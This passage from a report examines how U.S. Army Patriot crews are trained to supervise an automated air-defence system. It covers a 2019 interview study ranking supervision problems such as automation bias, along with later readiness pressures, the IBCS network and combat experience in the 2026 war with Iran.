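In October 2016, three months before Hawley published *Patriot Wars*, Drzymala and colleagues took a list of eight problems to the Army's air defence school to learn what makes Patriot hard to supervise and how to train soldiers to supervise it. They had found plenty of research on how to design automated systems and on how people fail to supervise them, but little on how to teach the skills involved. The Army Research Institute sponsored the study, which they published in 2019.

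### Eight problems on cards

The researchers interviewed 29 people. Fifteen were crew members who worked in either a battery's Engagement Control Station or the battalion's cabin, and they averaged 2.9 years' experience with Patriot. Eight trainers averaged 13 years and four evaluators about 10. Two more trainers explained how an air battle unfolds so the researchers could see where each problem might arise. They also watched Patriot training and after-action reviews on nine occasions.

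Each interview began with a card sort. The soldier ranked eight problems, each named on a card, by how much harm they could do to a mission. The most harmful scored 8 and the least harmful 1. The published scores come from 26 rankings because they leave out three people who specialised in communications or launchers.

| Problem | Mean score | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 | 8 |
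| Failing to grasp and combine the information needed for situation awareness | 5.6 | 6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the tactical situation | 5.1 | 6 |
| Attentional tunnelling (fixing on one piece of information and neglecting the rest) | 4.8 | 5 |
| Losing track of what mode the system is in | 4.3 | 4 |
| Identifying tracks when the information conflicts | 3.8 | 4 |
| Automation bias | 3.0 | 2 |
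| Double-hatting (managing the system's settings while also running engagements) | 2.8 | 2 |

More than half of the soldiers put incomplete understanding of the system first. Automation bias, which Hawley's team had considered central to the shootdowns, came seventh. The soldiers most often gave it a 1, the lowest possible score, but at least one gave it an 8, and its scores varied more than those of any other problem.

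With so few rankings, each mean could be off by about 0.8 in either direction, even if the soldiers had been a random sample of the force. The gap between first and seventh place is much larger, but the order of neighbouring problems lower in the table could easily change with a different group of soldiers.

### Two explanations for the low rank of automation bias

The soldiers' own explanation was that the Army had stressed the severe consequences of automation bias throughout their training, so they would not simply go along with the system when deciding whether to fire. This agrees with Hawley's report that instructors had begun teaching trainees to question doubtful tracks. These soldiers at least knew about a danger that the crews of 2003 had heard little about.

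Knowing about the danger may not be enough, however, because an operator can know the Tornado shootdown well and still not know how fast an anti-radiation missile should fly.

The Army's air defence warrant officers, its technical specialists on Patriot, worried more about automation bias than the other groups did. Highly experienced soldiers said that operators might still rely too much on the computer in other ways, and that training had to guard constantly against complacency. Drzymala and colleagues suggested that the more soldiers knew about Patriot, the better they understood how automation bias could arise.

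The researchers concluded that the bias can come from gaps in knowledge as well as from unthinking obedience. For example, a poor briefing may leave an operator unaware that something in the area is affecting the system. Another operator may not know how a maintenance fault impairs the system's ability to identify threats. Both accept what the display shows because they have no reason to question it.

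On this reading, if poor knowledge of the system causes automation bias, soldiers who ranked poor knowledge first and automation bias at the bottom were already worried about the cause, and the low score does not make automation bias a minor danger. The soldiers may also have judged how likely each problem was, although the researchers had asked how harmful it could be. A soldier who ranks automation bias low because training has dealt with it, for example, is judging its likelihood.

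The second explanation fits the Tornado shootdown better, because the Patriot crew lacked the information and knowledge to doubt the symbol. But it depends on the views of a few warrant officers, and the researchers warned that the groups in their study were too small for statistical comparison. The warrant officers may also have worried more because many of them trained or evaluated crews and so often saw them make mistakes. And trainers with 13 years' experience would have joined Patriot soon after the shootdowns, when memories of the accidents were fresh.

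### What the soldiers said about mode and identification

By 2019, Patriot soldiers still disagreed about how serious it was to forget the system's mode, the error Hawley attributed to the tactical director near Karbala. Some dismissed the danger because their training covered it. Others ranked it higher because it could lead to damage to the system or to fratricide. The researchers said a crew that forgot the mode might switch off alerts or ignore them.

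Most soldiers saw little difficulty in identifying tracks if crews followed the procedures, because no soldier had to do it alone. Track identification is described as highly ranked in the paper's discussion, but the scores put it sixth. The soldiers expected trouble if an operator knew little about how different objects move, the main communications link failed, or several tasks needed attention at once. The shared procedure is weakest in those conditions, which the crew that shot down the Tornado had faced.

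### No measure of performance

The study recorded what soldiers believed about these problems. It did not measure how often they would approve a false engagement, so it cannot show whether crews who had been warned about automation bias did better than the 2003 crews. The researchers also examined records of past evaluations, but the paper does not report what they found. In 2017, DOT&E found that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, which is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the crews' confidence.

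Researchers had measured Patriot operators' performance long before the 2003 shootdowns. In *Effect of Personnel Quality on the Performance of Patriot Air Defense System*, Orvis, Childress and Polich (1992) studied how well operators protected their assets, destroyed hostile aircraft and conserved missiles. Soldiers with higher scores on the Armed Forces Qualification Test, the military's entrance exam, did better on all three. Scoring one category higher on the exam improved performance at least as much as another year on the job or frequent training. After aptitude, operator and unit experience had the most consistent effect.

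These results support Hawley's concern about inexperienced crews, but they also suggest that the Army could gain a good deal by selecting operators carefully, as the air traffic control service did. They are less informative about fratricide, because an operator who fires quickly at everything might destroy many hostile aircraft and still endanger friendly ones.

### How crews learned the system

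Soldiers told Drzymala and colleagues that they had taught themselves much of what they knew about Patriot, particularly on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. Even after certification, soldiers needed a great deal more training to learn what the system's information meant, especially when conditions were bad. A certified soldier might know which settings to change when ordered to, but not how the change would affect the system.

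The researchers also asked each soldier to name the one skill that would help most, and a few named two. Of the 31 answers, eight concerned knowledge of the system and seven concerned critical thinking or adapting to new situations. Another six concerned learning and remembering, because the soldiers had to read so much to stay up to date. They also wanted to know how to find things in the technical manuals.

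Formal training covered how to operate the system, but the Army taught and tested this mainly as procedure. Fifteen years after the Army board criticised rote drills, a soldier's grade still depended largely on changing settings correctly. Evaluators also looked at results, such as whether a crew had destroyed an incoming missile or avoided fratricide. These measures are useful, but a crew can get a good result by luck or because the exercise was easy.

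Situation awareness was harder to grade. Some soldiers said evaluators observed it directly, while others said evaluators could only infer it. Sometimes nobody realised that a crew had lost awareness until the review after the exercise.

Crews learned to cooperate mostly by trial and error through repeated exercises. Soldiers thought double-hatting was unavoidable because the tactical control officer would have to take over the assistant's tasks at some point. Yet crew members might not practise each other's jobs until they were deployed.

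Vigilance was the hardest skill to practise at home. Patriot operators typically work shifts of 12 to 24 hours on deployment, but they seldom watch a display for long before they deploy. A soldier's first long watch may therefore come where a real missile could appear. The more experienced soldiers recognised that attention fades during long shifts and that tired operators rely more on the automation.

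Soldiers spent long hours with working equipment on deployment, but this was not the coached practice Hawley's team had recommended, because a soldier studying alone has nobody to correct misunderstandings.

### Seven proposals

Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven changes to training:

1. Create standard measures of the skills needed for supervisory control, to use alongside the results of an exercise.
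2. Teach operators why the system behaves as it does, including its limits, instead of adding more procedures.
3. Give soldiers an early understanding of how the crew, the battalion and higher headquarters fit together, and who holds which information and authority.
4. Use team scenarios away from the consoles to discuss the "third and fourth order effects" of a decision, meaning its less immediate consequences.
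5. Teach crew resource management before crews begin air battle exercises.
6. Teach which data and messages a crew needs for situation awareness, and where they come from.
7. Have crew members learn each other's jobs before they deploy.

The third proposal might have helped the crew that shot down the Tornado, because a crew that understood what other units could see would have had more reason to ask its neighbouring battery. Under the fourth proposal, an instructor could have talked a battalion through its standby arrangement and asked what would happen if someone ordered the launchers to ready while the system was in automatic mode.

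Much of this repeats the advice of 2006, when Hawley's team asked for standards covering the whole job, teaching about the system's weaknesses, practice in critical thinking, and crew resource management. Researchers still saw a need for it thirteen years later, which suggests that the Army had adopted only part of it. The two sets of proposals are not independent, though, because the later team cited the earlier reports often and built some of their ideas into its interviews.

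The 2019 proposals would require much less of the Army. They do not include a longer apprenticeship, a minimum number of practice hours or a specialist career at the console. The researchers thought crew resource management might even shorten the time crews needed to certify. They hoped better teaching about the system would help units cope when experienced people left, whereas Hawley's team had wanted the Army to keep those people in their jobs.

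Units and schools could introduce most of the seven changes without new personnel rules, which makes them easier to adopt. The main obstacle would remain, because a lieutenant who learns the system's limits in a classroom still needs many hours of practice to use that knowledge in the last seconds before an impact. The proposals also do not specifically include exercises in which a friendly aircraft appears as a missile. The researchers did not test whether any of the changes would improve a crew's decisions.

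### Less time at home, and a growing force

Structured training depends on units having time and equipment at home. After a deployment, the Army sends Patriot equipment away for repair and is supposed to return it within 180 days. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed this process in 2018. Its report, *Military Readiness*, found that only one of the seven battalions that went through the process between fiscal years 2014 and 2017 received its equipment on time. Unit officials told the auditors that the delays had reduced their training for the next mission.

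Patriot soldiers also spent only 1.8 times as long at home as on deployment, according to Army data reported in Army Times' *Army looks to ease burden on missile defense soldiers* (2020). That was slightly below the Pentagon's requirement, which MilitarySpot gives as two years at home after a year's deployment. If a battalion's equipment was under repair for more than six months of its time at home, its crews had little more than a year to practise on it.

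It is less clear whether the strain drove experienced people out. Jason Sherman (2021) reported in *Senior DOD official* that Pentagon leaders feared soldiers were leaving Patriot units because they deployed so often and so unpredictably. But according to Defense One (2023), the Army's quick-deployment air defence forces reached 109.7% of their retention target in 2022, when air defenders were deploying at twice the rate of the Army as a whole. The retention figure counts soldiers who stay in the Army, including experienced Patriot operators who re-enlist and then leave their crews for other jobs.

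The Army does not appear to publish how long its console operators have been in their jobs. The average of 2.9 years in the 2019 study is a rare figure, but it covers fifteen people, a few of whom did not operate the consoles.

Patriot units were still under pressure in July 2025, when General James Mingus, the Army's second most senior officer, called Patriot its "most stressed force element". TWZ's *Overstretched U.S. Army Patriot Air Defense Force To Grow By A Quarter* reports that Mingus counted 14 battalions available for operations, one of which had been in the Middle East for close to 500 days. The Army planned to add three battalions, plus another to defend Guam.

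More battalions should eventually mean fewer deployments for each. At first, however, the expansion could make crews less experienced, because every new battalion needs tactical directors, control officers and trainers, many of whom will have to come from existing units.

In 2006 maintenance took up more than half of the course for enlisted operators. In April 2026 the Army also created a separate specialty for finding and repairing faults in Patriot and other air defence systems, as described in the U.S. Army's *Establishment of Military Occupational Specialty (MOS) 14W* (2026). If these repairers take over enough of the maintenance, operators could spend more of their course learning to fight an air battle.

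Sources disagree about what the new job is. Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) describes it as a merger of two jobs, Patriot operator and launcher crew member. An official told Task & Purpose that the Army was keeping both jobs and adding a more versatile third one. The official's account fits the Army's own description better. A merger would probably have the opposite effect on training, since each soldier would have more to learn.

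### Training for the new command system

The Army is connecting Patriot to the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), a network that links radars and launchers that used to work as separate batteries. Soldiers direct them from an Engagement Operations Center. Drzymala and colleagues had this change in mind and watched three days of IBCS operational testing.

IBCS could give crews much better information. An operator who doubts one radar's classification may be able to check it against another radar's data, which the isolated crew that fired on the Tornado could not do. This will help less if several radars share a fault, as may have happened near Karbala. The network also gives soldiers more to understand, and they had already ranked incomplete understanding of a single Patriot system as their first problem.

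How well crews are prepared for IBCS is not publicly known. In March 2023 DOT&E put its findings on the system's performance in a classified report. The following year DOT&E was still asking the Army to correct the deficiencies it had found, according to its *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. A second major test began in June 2025 and was due to end in early 2026. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), problems with the simulated threats had delayed the test, and its results would also be classified. The report's public entry on IBCS does not discuss crew training. The report also has no separate entry for Patriot among the Army's programmes, so it does not update the 2017 finding on Patriot training.

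The U.S. Army announced that soldiers from a Patriot battalion used IBCS in October 2025 to destroy two manoeuvring cruise missiles, each with the first interceptor. This is good evidence that a crew could operate the new system against hostile targets, but no evidence of what the same crew would do if the system displayed a friendly aircraft as a missile.

The Army develops IBCS software in increments, which is closer to what Ding recommends than Patriot's waterfall process was. But GAO's *Army Modernization* (2025) found that the Army had not fully applied leading practices for product development to seven of its air and missile defence projects.

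DOT&E also promises to pay more attention to operators' workload, fatigue and frustration in military systems generally. It says surveys are often the only way to assess these. Surveys suit that purpose, but they are a poor way to find out whether operators can catch the computer's errors.

### The war with Iran

The war that began on 28 February 2026 has tested Patriot crews far more heavily than the invasion of Iraq did. There appears to be no public official finding that an American Patriot crew has fired on a friendly aircraft during the war, and two known friendly-fire incidents have been attributed to other shooters. Central Command, or CENTCOM (2026), attributed the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March to Kuwaiti air defences. All six aviators survived. Later reports, summarised in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, suggested that a Kuwaiti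 fighter shot them down. In December the military blamed another American aircraft for the loss of an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Scripps News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz due to 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

The absence of a reported Patriot fratricide is encouraging, but there appears to be no public account of which mode crews used against aircraft and missiles, how many false tracks they saw, or how often an operator stopped a mistaken engagement. Without those facts, nobody outside the military can tell whether the absence is due to better crews, better software or the way commanders separated aircraft from missile fire.

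Senior soldiers' comments about the crews have concerned their alertness. Noel Del Real, a chief warrant officer in the command responsible for air defence in the Middle East, told Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Air Defense Focus Shifts* that soldiers enter a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode" once they accept that they are the enemy's main target. This differs sharply from the boredom Vane described, and frequent attacks may well keep operators awake. But fear of being the target can also make a crew quicker to believe a symbol that appears to show something heading straight for them.

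By August 2026 the command had shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in fourteen months, giving many of its soldiers combat experience that few Patriot operators had in 2003. They have seen how real threats behave on their displays, which should help them notice when a supposed threat looks wrong. But they have also seen the system work many times, which could make them overconfident, as apparent success in 1991 made the Army. Their trainers will have to teach them to recognise situations for which their combat experience has not prepared them.
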